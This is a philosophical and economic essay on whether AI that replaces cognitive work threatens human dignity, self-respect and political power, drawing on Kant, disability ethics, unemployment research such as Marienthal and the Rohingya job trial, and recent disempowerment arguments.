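Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork* in English, imagines a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings under common moral laws that they all give to themselves. In this kingdom "everything has either a price or a dignity" (Mary Gregor's translation, quoted in Specter of Reason's *Kant on Morality and Dignity*, 2010). A thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent. Whatever is above all price, and so has no equivalent, has a dignity.

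Kant held that skill and diligence in labour have a market price, while wit and imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Premise 4 depends on the claim that a machine can be an equivalent for a person's labour. Kant could accept this, since he already thought labour had equivalents. On his view, if a machine took over a hotel receptionist's night shift, the receptionist would still have dignity, which has no equivalent.

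If Kant is right, it is a category mistake to think that cheap AI lowers human dignity, because dignity does not depend on market prices.

Bader's *The dignity of humanity* argues that it is better to speak of humanity's status than of its value. On this reading, to have dignity is to belong to the group over which everyone's principles of action must be able to hold as universal laws. Dignity is therefore not an enormous amount of what price measures, though Kant's remark that it is infinitely above any price can make it sound that way. This also explains why abundance lowers the price of water but a larger population doesn't lessen anyone's dignity, just as a country's sixty-millionth citizen is no less important a citizen than the first.

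Dignity has practical consequences for employers. Kant's rule is to treat people as ends and never merely as means. It allows hiring, because each side uses the other by agreement. A lying promise, Kant's own example, breaks the rule because the victim cannot agree to what is really going on. A firm that tells its claims handlers their jobs are safe, so that they will train the software about to replace them, wrongs them even if it pays full wages to the last day. A firm that tells them the truth and then dismisses them may cut their income just as much without treating them merely as means. The workers may have other complaints, such as being left with nothing to live on, but those need a separate argument.

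### When a machine can reason

Kant wrote that autonomy is the basis of the dignity "of human and of every rational nature". On this view, a machine that was rational in his sense would also have dignity.

Kant's sense of rationality is narrower than the economists'. He separated rules of skill, which tell people how to reach whatever goal they have, from moral laws. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as rules of skill, because each achieves its purpose. Much of the general cognition that employers pay for is skill of this kind, in which the employer sets the goal and the worker finds the means. Autonomy is the capacity to ask whether everyone could adopt the principle behind an action, and to act on the answer. AI could therefore do all the thinking that anybody pays for, and make premise 3 true, without having the autonomy that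 Kant thought gives people dignity.

It is harder to say whether AI could also have autonomy. Developers train models to follow written principles, and a model that refuses to help a poisoner is following a kind of law. Kant would have asked whether the model gave itself that law. A being that obeys a rule only because of a reward is not governing itself, and developers train models partly with rewards. But parents also use rewards to teach children, and few people would conclude that those children lack autonomy as adults. There is no agreed test, for machines or people, of when following a rule becomes governing oneself.

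Kant considered minds superior to human ones. He described a perfectly good will that does right without needing commands, and a sovereign in the kingdom of ends who has no needs and unlimited power. The ordinary members remain ends in themselves beside this sovereign, and the moral law binds them all equally. Kant was thinking of God, but the same reasoning would apply to a machine that had autonomy and reasoned better than any human being.

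Philosophers now put the same idea in terms of moral status, the standing that gives a being rights against others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that most non-utilitarian philosophers think moral status has a threshold and is equal for everyone above it. Rawls compares this to a circle, in which some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. If human dignity works like this, a machine that outthinks everybody would have the same status as people, and no one would lose theirs.

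The weakness of this answer is that its defenders must explain why a small difference in ability at the threshold matters so much while a huge difference above it doesn't matter at all. Some philosophers think this can't be explained and hold that status rises with the relevant abilities, so a sufficiently able machine would outrank people. Others could accept the threshold and add a higher one that only machines had crossed. The encyclopedia notes that ranking beings who are above the threshold would go against common sense, but people have never had to deal with anything far above the cleverest human.

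The best reply is that the threshold marks a relationship between people more than an amount of ability. Stephen Darwall, for example, bases equal dignity on the authority to hold others to account and to answer to them. A brilliant barrister and her slow-witted client can each complain if the other breaks a promise, and the barrister's brilliance gives her complaint no extra weight. If a machine were cleverer than both of them and could also make and keep promises, they would still owe each other the same things.

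### The older argument about disability

Drawing the line at reason leaves some human beings outside it. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, over people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan compared people with severe cognitive disabilities with animals. Scientists run painful and often lethal experiments on primates for the sake of human health, while strict rules protect a person who cannot consent to research, even if she understands it no better than the primate does. If reason and self-awareness justify the difference, she should lose her protection, so anyone who thinks she should keep it needs another justification for experimenting on the primate. Philosophers who argue this way have mostly wanted to change how people treat animals or think about abortion, but their argument also has implications for disabled people.

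Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, disputes both the facts and the method. She sees no reason to assume that any human being entirely lacks the relevant capacities, and tests can easily miss the abilities of someone who does not speak. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually and sometimes stops early, so some people very probably do lack them. Kittay also thinks no argument should persuade us to give up the conviction that subjecting such a person to dangerous experiments would be terribly wrong. McMahan gives firm convictions some weight but thinks they can be mistaken, and Singer gives them no special authority.

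*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) finds that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's supports its author's conclusions, and that both theories rest on deeply held convictions about who must count as a moral equal. That seems to describe the dispute accurately, but it doesn't follow that all such convictions are equally good.

Almost all philosophers on both sides accept that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have full moral status. Wherever the threshold for that status is, it is far below what employers ask for, and a translator who has lost a job to AI meets it as easily as a physicist does.

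Infants are a harder case, because they cannot yet reason, keep promises or answer to anybody. Basing status on the genetic basis for moral agency would include them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that it would also include almost all human embryos, which many people would find unacceptable. Russell DiSilvestro proposes instead that everyone has the capacity to acquire the capacity for reason, since some future technology might supply it. But any laptop could also acquire that capacity if someone wrote the right software, and it is hard to believe that laptops already have dignity on that basis.

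In another approach, a representative reasons on a disabled person's behalf, helping them to decide, remember or vote. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, agree that this helps many people to run their own lives and secure their political rights. But they argue that it cannot establish equality for someone with no self-consciousness at all, presumably because the helper would then do all the thinking. The same limit would apply if the helper were an AI.

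### Other grounds for dignity

Reason is not the only possible ground, and the others give different answers for the people whom it leaves in doubt.

| Ground of worth | Infant | Retired person | Person with profound cognitive disability | Worker replaced yesterday | Machine that reasons as well as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of work | None | Usually none | Usually little or none | Much lower than the day before | Whatever its owner can charge |
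| Contribution | To her family | Past work, and often unpaid work now | Mostly to those close to them | Interrupted | Large |
| Reason, above a threshold | Not yet | Yes | Doubtful for some | Yes | Yes, if it governs itself |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes | Unknown |
| Relationships | Yes | Yes, unless they have outlived them | Yes, if someone cares for them | Yes | Perhaps |
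| Membership of humankind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| God's image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in Catholic teaching |

The replaced worker is the easiest case. Losing the job changes the price of their work and interrupts their contribution, but it does not affect any other basis for their worth. Retirement has the same effect on millions of people every year, and few of their children think that they have lost their dignity.

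Basing dignity on sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, includes infants and nearly everyone with a profound disability, which fixes the worst gap in accounts based on reason. It also separates dignity from intelligence completely. A system that felt nothing would have no moral claims, even if it pushed the price of human thinking close to zero. But feeling comes in degrees. For a utilitarian, a being's claims grow with the strength and number of its interests, so a machine with stronger feelings than ours, or a million copies of a machine with ordinary feelings, could outweigh a town full of people. Anyone who wants equality has to treat sentience as a threshold too, and must explain, as defenders of reason must, why differences above the threshold don't affect dignity.

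Kittay bases human worth on relationships. Parents owe their daughter care because she is their daughter, whatever her abilities, and Kittay thinks something similar holds between human beings in general. This describes well how most people think about a baby or a disabled brother. But if worth depended on actual affection, a widower who had outlived all his friends would have less of it than a popular man, and chatbots would gain standing merely because some people are deeply attached to them. Kittay can avoid both results by saying that being some mother's child is enough, whether or not anyone still cares, but that is close to saying that being human is enough.

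If dignity rests on membership of humankind, every human being has it equally, and no progress in AI could change that. Singer calls this view speciesism and compares it to racism, because it favours a biological group for no further reason. In *Cognitive disability, misfortune, and justice*, McMahan (1996) is less dismissive and allows that belonging to the same species gives people a reason to put the interests of severely disabled humans ahead of those of animals with similar abilities. Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humankind more boldly. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who proposed to manage human affairs for the greater good, and thought that a person who supported them could fairly be asked which side he was on. The view's weakness is that it would deny dignity to a machine that could suffer, reason and keep its word, simply because it was not human.

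The last ground is religious. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In that 1891 letter, Leo XIII defended industrial workers, condemned employers who treated people merely as a means of making money, and held that a freely agreed wage could still be unjust if it was too low to live on. Catholic teaching bases such claims on the belief that God made every human being in his image. Two Vatican departments applied this belief to AI in a January 2025 note, *Antiqua et Nova*. They warned against valuing people by the work they can do and said that the dignity of the unborn, the unconscious and old people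 who are suffering is intact.

If people have dignity because they are made in God's image, then the infant, the pensioner, the disabled person and the dismissed worker have it equally and none of them can lose it. This argument gives people who don't believe in God no reason to agree, though many accept its conclusion on other grounds. Believers also have to say what the image consists of. Thomas Aquinas placed it in the intellect, which would bring back the questions about infants and thinking machines. Other theologians place it in humanity's relationship with God or in the task of caring for the world, neither of which depends on anybody's intelligence.

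### Defining intelligence by paid work

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that the usual way of defining advanced AI may teach people to forget human dignity, even if that dignity is safe in theory. She objects to definitions like OpenAI's, which compares machines with people at economically valuable work, because they reduce human intelligence to what a market will pay for. Before anyone compares people with machines, these definitions have already excluded abilities such as grieving for a friend or knowing when an apology is due. Vallor once asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

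Economists can reply that an economic definition of AI makes no claim about human worth, just as James Watt made no claim about the worth of horses when he rated steam engines in horsepower. They want a term for the kind of machine that would change wages, and adding consciousness or empathy to the definition would make it useless for that purpose. The steam shovel in Wiener's example undercut the labourer although it had neither.

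The reply is correct about the definition, but Vallor makes the stronger argument about how people use it. Headlines soon shorten "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" to "superhuman", and readers can't tell which words were dropped. Her flat statement that AI systems are "dark inside" is weaker. It may well be true, but nobody has a reliable test for it, and her main point doesn't depend on it, because people would still be more than problem-solvers if machines turned out to have feelings too.

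### Equal dignity where cleverness pays

Michael Young, the British sociologist who made the word "meritocracy" famous, meant it as a warning. *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) is a satire in which a complacent scholar describes the Britain of 2034, where the top jobs go to people who combine a high IQ with effort. Because everyone has had a chance, a docker can no longer blame the class system for his position, and he and his boss agree that each is where he deserves to be. The people at the bottom eventually revolt. Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that something like this has really happened. Successful people forget how much they owe to luck, and the rest feel that their failure is their own fault. He thinks even a perfectly fair competition would do this damage, because having talents that the market happens to reward is a matter of luck.

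Gomberg explains why people judge one another's worth by money. He proposes that people tend to see stable institutions as just, since it is depressing to believe in an injustice that will never change. They then infer that people probably deserve what they have, so those with more must be better in some way. Rawls and Joshua Cohen hoped that equal citizenship would protect everyone's self-respect in a just society that still had some inequality. Gomberg replies that equal citizenship is not enough, because people also want respect for what they have done as individuals, and a low income looks like evidence that they haven't done much. Michael Walzer suggested stopping money from buying prestige, but Gomberg doubts that any society with money can do this.

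The competition is also unfair from the start. Gomberg cites a survey of 146 elite American colleges in which 3 per cent of students came from the poorest quarter of families and 10 per cent from the poorer half. He admits that his overall argument is not conclusive, and that the harm is probably smaller where incomes are closer together. His principle describes contempt, which is different from a loss of dignity. If Kant is right, people who meet with contempt keep their full dignity, which is why the contempt wrongs them.

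Dignity protects people only if others act on it, though. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that the state then used to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Although the country had declared all men equal at its founding, its states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Buck's label seems to have been wrong, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school. But the state would have wronged Buck just as much if the label had been accurate.

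AI could weaken the habit of ranking people by intelligence. Few people now admire a clerk for doing long division quickly, and if machines outthought everyone, a high IQ might come to seem about as important as good handwriting. The years before that could be worse than the present. As long as only the ablest people could add anything to what AI did, intelligence would separate the well paid from everyone else more sharply than any school exam has, and by Gomberg's principle the well paid would think they deserved their pay. Once nobody's thinking earned much, the largest incomes would go to the people who owned the machines. By the same principle, others would come to regard the owners as better people, though many of them would have inherited their shares.

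## Self-respect and meaning when one's work is not needed

An accountant who loses her job to software still has dignity in Kant's sense, but she may feel useless. Restrepo ends his chapter with this problem, even though workers in his model still earn positive wages. He writes that work gave people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. Today the economy would collapse if half its workers went home, he argues, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

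His model supports the remark. In the economy of reports and lessons, once there are 9,999 units of compute, output falls by only 0.005 per cent if half of the 100 people quit. The standard Cobb-Douglas formula implies that if half the workers quit in an economy where labour earns 60 per cent of income, output would fall by about a third, even if the remaining workers could keep every power station and hospital open.

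However, a single worker's departure hardly affects strangers in either economy. When a bus driver resigns, the company stops paying him and hires someone else. He knows that the city could manage without him but not without bus drivers. Restrepo's remark is about the importance people have as members of a group that others depend on.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone wants, whatever else they want. It consists of believing that one's plans are worth carrying out and being confident that one can carry them out. People get both partly from others who appreciate what they do. Rawls thought it was normally enough to belong to one group whose members value one's efforts. An amateur choir could be such a group, even if machines sang better. In the 1990s, however, he wrote that citizens without the opportunity for meaningful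 work lose self-respect and come to feel caught in their society instead of belonging to it, and he wanted the state to act as employer of last resort.

Someone who loses a job can lose income, daily structure, recognition from others, and the knowledge that their effort makes a difference. These losses usually occur together, so researchers need unusual cases to separate their effects.

### Marienthal

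The textile mill that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel took a research team there in the winter of 1931–32 and published their findings in 1933. About three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. The researchers collected time sheets and household budgets, and they watched the main street from out of sight. They saw 39 of 68 men stop at least three times while walking along it, compared with 3 of 32 women.

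The men had more time to read than ever, and the library had stopped charging, but loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931. Men who filled in time sheets could remember little of their days besides getting up, eating lunch and going to bed. One entered "in the meantime, midday comes around" for an hour of his morning. The women still had children and houses to look after, so their days still had a routine. Yet many who had once worked a full shift and done the housework at night wanted to work at the mill again, for the companionship as well as the money.

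Poverty may explain a lot of this. When the researchers sorted families by morale, monthly income for each adult was 34 schillings in the families they called unbroken and 19 in those they called apathetic. Two years of eating badly could also make a man walk slowly.

Jahoda turned the study into a theory in the 1980s. She argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, contact with people outside the family, shared purposes, a social position and regular activity. They could get each of these elsewhere, but only employment imposes all of them on most adults every day. The psychologist David Fryer objected that this makes people sound passive. In his view, the unemployed suffer mainly because poverty and insecurity stop them from planning their own lives. Enough money should therefore cure most of the harm if Fryer is right, but not if Jahoda is.

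### What money explains

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in 1998 that unemployment lowered working-age German men's satisfaction with life by far more than the accompanying fall in income could explain. They used six years of surveys that interview the same people every year and ask them to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared each man with himself in other years, because gloomy men might be more likely to lose their jobs. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel later pointed out that losing a job also lowers future earnings, so a comparison with current income overstates the effect of joblessness itself. The non-monetary loss shrinks when they allow for this, but it does not disappear. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who had been unemployed did not fully recover their earlier satisfaction even after they found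 work.

Unemployment seems to do more harm to how people judge their lives than to how they feel during an ordinary day. Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to go through the previous day episode by episode and say how they had felt. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, but their days were about as pleasant on average, because the employed had spent much of theirs at work and had not enjoyed it much.

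Because most recipients kept their jobs, cash trials measure what money adds to a life that includes work and provide little evidence about whether it can replace work. A German pilot paid 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They became more satisfied with their lives and worked about as much as the comparison group. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), written by some of the evaluators, reviews the pilot. In a larger American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

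### Retirement

Retired people give up a wage, a timetable and colleagues all at once, yet few of them are as unhappy as the unemployed. To isolate one reason, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb studied Germans who were already long-term unemployed when they reached retirement. These people's daily lives and incomes barely changed, but their life satisfaction rose sharply. The life satisfaction of people who retired straight from a job hardly changed.

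The label did change, from unemployed to retired. Neighbours expect an unemployed man of 60 to have a job, but they don't expect it of a pensioner. This is good evidence that recognition, or at least freedom from disapproval, matters separately from income and structure. Retirement may still harm some people. Deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at 62, when many of them start to draw a public pension and stop work.

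Pensioners can also look back on decades of work. A 25-year-old whom nobody has ever needed to hire would have as much free time as a pensioner but no past work to look back on.

### Paid work against equal cash

The best experiment on the subject took place among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally hold formal jobs there and many of whom have nothing to do. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people aged 18 to 45 to three groups. One group did paid survey work, another received a weekly payment of the same value without working, and the third was a control group.

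The work raised psychosocial well-being much more than the cash did. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that the cash did not improve well-being, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. The gains from work were concentrated among men. When asked, 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

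The cash group received the same amount, so income cannot explain the difference. This is strong evidence against the view that money cures most of the harm. It is less clear which other losses the job made up for, because it gave people a reason to get up, somebody to report to and a task whose results the researchers wanted. Some volunteers may also have hoped that unpaid work would lead to more paid work. Including a pointless job at the same pay, such as filling in forms that nobody read, would have helped to separate the effect of structure from the effect of usefulness.

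A weaker test took place in Marienthal itself. From 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed people in the municipality that includes the old mill village. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomised who started first. Participants reported more secure incomes, better-structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose and standing, though their physical health did not change. The jobs helped even though participants knew the state had created them for their benefit. But the work, such as restoring furniture, was of some use, and no machine was available to do it better.

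### A machine that nobody has switched on

These studies compare people who have work with people who do not. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, instead asks whether a machine can take the meaning out of a job while a person still does it. In his model, workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own effort makes. If a machine could do the task, the worker's output is just as useful, but their effort makes less difference, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

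A hospital translator, for example, writes one leaflet a day. If she stayed at home, a less careful colleague would write it and patients would be worse off. Knowing this is worth £20 a day to her, so she works for £150 when she would otherwise want £170. Then a company demonstrates software that writes leaflets as good as hers. Patients would now be just as well off without her, so she loses the satisfaction that was worth £20 a day to her.

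Who bears that loss depends on how her pay is set. If wages adjust fully, the hospital must pay her £170 a day to keep her, up from £150. Software that costs £160 a day to run would have been more expensive than her before the demonstration, but would now be cheaper. If instead a contract fixes her pay at £162, which is £12 more than she used to need, she bears the first £12 of the loss herself and will leave unless the hospital pays her another £8.

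The developer can charge the hospital a fee of up to £10 a day on top of the running cost, but only because its own demonstration destroyed the satisfaction people got from the work. A leaflet that used to cost society £150 a day now costs £160. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable even when it makes people worse off overall. Meaningful jobs pay less than equally hard dull ones, and this used to protect them from automation, but in his model developers have an extra reason to target them. Another version of Gans's abstract distinguishes improving a machine's quality, which makes the output better, from publicity alone, which only weakens the human work the machine competes with.

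The model is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how much people care about the difference they personally make. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that the model also counts satisfaction that rests on a mistaken belief. A translator who wrongly thought herself irreplaceable would lose that satisfaction when she learned the truth, and not everyone would call that a harm. In the example, though, she was right until the software arrived. An exaggerated demonstration of the software would be worse, because it would replace a true belief with a false one.

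*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a test of Gans's effect. In a survey experiment with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, the researchers told some participants that a piece of creative work came from AI and others that the identical work came from a person. Those told it came from AI found the task less meaningful and were less willing to put effort into it. This supports the idea that beliefs alone can make a task less meaningful. However, these participants believed that AI had actually done the work, whereas Gans's effect requires only that AI could do it.

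Robots so far seem to have had a modest effect on how meaningful people find their work. Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev found in 2024 that an average 389 per cent increase in robot use across twenty European countries went with a 3.5 per cent fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs. AI may affect better-liked work than robots did. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of which jobs machines can do with survey data on how satisfying and meaningful people find them. In 2013 the most automatable jobs were the least satisfying, but by 2023 that pattern had disappeared, and the exposed jobs included teaching and therapy. Within jobs, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) finds that the tasks workers link with happiness or a sense of agency may be especially exposed. Exposure means only that AI could do or speed up part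 of the work, so neither result predicts who will lose a job.

### Who would give up their job

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The 7,106 respondents with jobs were offered a guaranteed income, with their benefits preserved, that rose in steps from 60 to 120 per cent of their salary. At each step they said whether they would quit.

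Slightly more than half of respondents would quit for 80 per cent of their salary, about 65 per cent for 90 per cent, and about 75 per cent for all of it. One in five refused even 120 per cent. The refusal rate was 16 per cent in Britain, 18 per cent in Denmark and the United States, and 29 per cent in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates and office workers. Low earners (21 per cent) and high earners (22 per cent) refused at about the same rate.

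Jacobs writes the income that would just persuade someone to quit as

*T* = *M* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)/α

where *M* is the salary, *N*₁ is everything besides money that the person gets from working, *N*₀ is everything besides money that they would get from not working, and α converts satisfaction into money. For a woman who earns £30,000 and would leave for £24,000, the second term is minus £6,000. She may value her colleagues and her sense of purpose, but she values her free time more. On this reading the non-monetary side of work is a net cost for about two-thirds of workers, and worth more than a fifth of their salary to the one in five who refused every offer.

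This fits poorly with Jacobs's main finding that most workers are attached to their jobs for reasons other than pay. Jacobs sorted people by what they rated most important at work, and classed 33 per cent as motivated by the work itself, 23 per cent by community, 17 per cent by status and only 26 per cent by pay and benefits. But nearly a third had given two or three motives the same top score, and Jacobs broke the ties in favour of the rarer motive, so someone who rated pay and purpose as equally vital could count as motivated by purpose. People who cared most about the work itself did hold out for more, by 2 to 6 per cent of salary, and 23 per cent of them refused every offer, compared with 14 per cent of those motivated by pay.

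Many of those who would quit do not plan to stop working. If they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 55 per cent of status-driven workers would look for other paid work or start a business, as would 39 per cent of those motivated mainly by pay. Status-driven workers also asked for the least money to leave. The amounts people asked for are therefore what they would take to leave a particular job while other jobs still exist, and probably understate what they would want for giving up paid work altogether. A worker displaced by a cognitive substitute could not use the money to find a better position.

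Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to take their job would quit for less money. For each standard deviation of perceived threat, the amount fell by 3.4 percentage points of salary among those who valued the work itself and by 2.1 points among those who worked for pay. Gans's model predicts this pattern, because a threatened job has less meaning left to give up. But people who expect to lose their job also have good reason to accept any decent offer, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

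People judge a society without jobs differently from how they judge quitting their own job. Time (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52 per cent would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent in one with guaranteed incomes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* records some of the reasons people gave for choosing jobs. One participant expected that many others would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep. Much of the worry about idleness is that other people would be idle. In Jacobs's survey, by contrast, 57 per cent of those who valued their work for its own sake said they would volunteer or care for someone.

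### Purpose without usefulness

Amodei argues that society has to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile. He points out that people don't need to be the best in the world at something to find purpose in it. This is plainly true of most amateur footballers, but less obviously true of a nurse, who may not mind that better nurses exist but would mind if her patients did equally well without any nurses.

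In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should welcome their end. But he also recognizes that machines would take over more than jobs. According to the philosopher Scripter, Danaher draws on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning. On this kind of theory, contributing to something valuable, such as curing a disease or discovering a truth, is part of what makes a life meaningful. If machines make the cures and discoveries, people lose those achievements. Danaher's solution is a life built around games, broadly defined as activities in which people accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. A climber's skill, courage and friendships are real even though she could have taken a helicopter to the summit.

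Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers not only the loss of paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy, but also deep redundancy, in which machines would make much of leisure pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise to stay fit or practise to learn the piano if technology could supply the result directly. Bostrom argues that people would still have things to live for, including pleasure, rich experience and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Some purposes depend on other people's wishes or on tradition, so no machine can fulfil them. For example, a recording would not satisfy a grandmother who wants her grandson to learn her song.

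The opposing view is that a hobby can supply almost everything except being needed. A team in an escape room may show as much skill and loyalty as a lifeboat crew, but nobody's life depends on them. Althorpe's *What is Meaningful Work?* holds that meaningful work must be complex and must also involve people in its contribution to others, because people in a society depend on one another. On that account, a hobby falls short of meaningful work however absorbing or enjoyable it is. Creating an artificial need does not quite solve this. If the pensioners switched off their automatic kitchen every Thursday so that their volunteer could cook, they would need her only for as long as they chose to leave it off.

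Bostrom's last category offers the better reply, since it includes cases where someone really needs a particular person, as a child needs her father at bedtime. But some people are needed in this way much more than others. A divorced receptionist whose children live abroad may get most of her sense of being needed from the guests. If she lost her job, a chess club would only partly replace that.

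Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, argues that the relationship between work and meaning varies widely between people and historical periods. Jacobs's survey fits this, and such variation is a reason to doubt any single answer. Danaher and Bostrom are probably right about the large group who would quit for less than their salary and had plans for the time. Their views are less helpful for the fifth who would not quit for any amount listed.

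### When nearly everyone has lost their work

Almost all this evidence comes from people without work in societies where most other adults have it. Some of the harm should shrink if everyone is out of work. If nobody expected adults to have jobs, neighbours would not see being without one as a failure. Andrew Clark found in British survey data that unemployment hurt people's well-being less when more people in their region or household were also out of work. The finding on German pensioners is consistent with this.

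It is harder to predict whether people's weeks would have structure. A rich society could provide schools, teams and festivals, but it might also have to give people a reason to attend. Marienthal's clubs were lively while the mill was running and declined after it closed, even though members had more time for them. But Marienthal's people were poor and frightened, and people in a rich society would not be.

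The knowledge that one's effort makes a difference could become even scarcer. An unemployed bus driver today can hope to rejoin a group that the city depends on. After AGI there might be no such group to rejoin, and sharing the loss with everyone else would not restore the knowledge that one's effort matters. Keynes feared in 1930 that solving the economic problem would leave even comfortable people "deprived of [their] traditional purpose".

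The Rohingya refugee camps are the closest thing to a test of whether joblessness stops being harmful once it is normal. Work there has been scarce for almost everyone for years, so there is probably little shame in being without it, yet a job still did far more for people than the same amount of cash. This is some evidence that the harm would remain, though refugees who are poor, confined and recently uprooted are unlike the citizens of a rich automated country. Most of the benefit also went to men, many of whom had presumably grown up expecting to support a family. Children who grow up without that expectation might not miss work. The nearest existing example is the children of the very rich, but they have grown up surrounded by people who work.

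## Income and political power when most labour is not needed

A receptionist who has lost her job to software still needs an income, even if she no longer minds losing the job. Suppose the government pays her £1,500 a month. She now depends on a government that hardly depends on her, because she pays no tax on wages and cannot put pressure on it by striking. If a later government cuts the payment to £500, she can protest and vote against it, but several economists and AI researchers doubt that this would protect her for long. They think most people could end up powerless, and perhaps destitute, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

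They treat this as a catastrophic risk because it might be permanent. Voters can repeal a bad tax, but if they lose the power to repeal laws, they cannot vote to get it back.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large firms look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so even a selfish one has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. Technology firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals would otherwise have hired them.

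AI that can do most jobs takes away the state's financial reason to educate people. Suppose a state spends £120,000 educating a girl who will earn £1.5 million in her working life and pay a third of it, £500,000, in tax. If cheap AI cuts her lifetime earnings to £150,000, she will pay only £50,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would spend the £120,000 on power stations for data centres instead. Her parents may still want a human teacher for her, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the school.

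The state would depend on taxes from the firms that own or use the AI. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' accounts start to look like those of oil producers. They also expect competition between states to discourage support for citizens, since a state that taxed its AI firms to pay for it could fall behind one that let the firms reinvest.

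The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, calculates that labour's share of American income would have to drop from 57 to roughly 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue fell at all. Unless the share kept falling, growth would restore the revenue by the following year. This is a fair answer to the worry that governments will soon run out of money, but it doesn't address Drago and Laine's fear that a government could have plenty of money without needing workers to get it.

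A better objection is that governments already spend vast sums on people who bring in no money, for example on hip replacements for 85-year-olds. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who run a company that aims to automate all work, point out in *Life after work* (2025) that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. Pensioners get much of it, partly because they vote and partly because the taxpayers who fund it expect to grow old themselves. People can evidently do well without bringing in money if they have some influence over the government. The argument therefore depends on whether they would keep that influence once most labour is not needed.

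### Clerks and soldiers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think people could lose political power without anybody setting out to take it. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott, but also just by working in them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, though it is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it. A benefits clerk can accept a widow's form after the deadline, but software would reject it unless somebody had built it to make exceptions. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Armed drones given the same order would have attacked unless somebody had built them to refuse.

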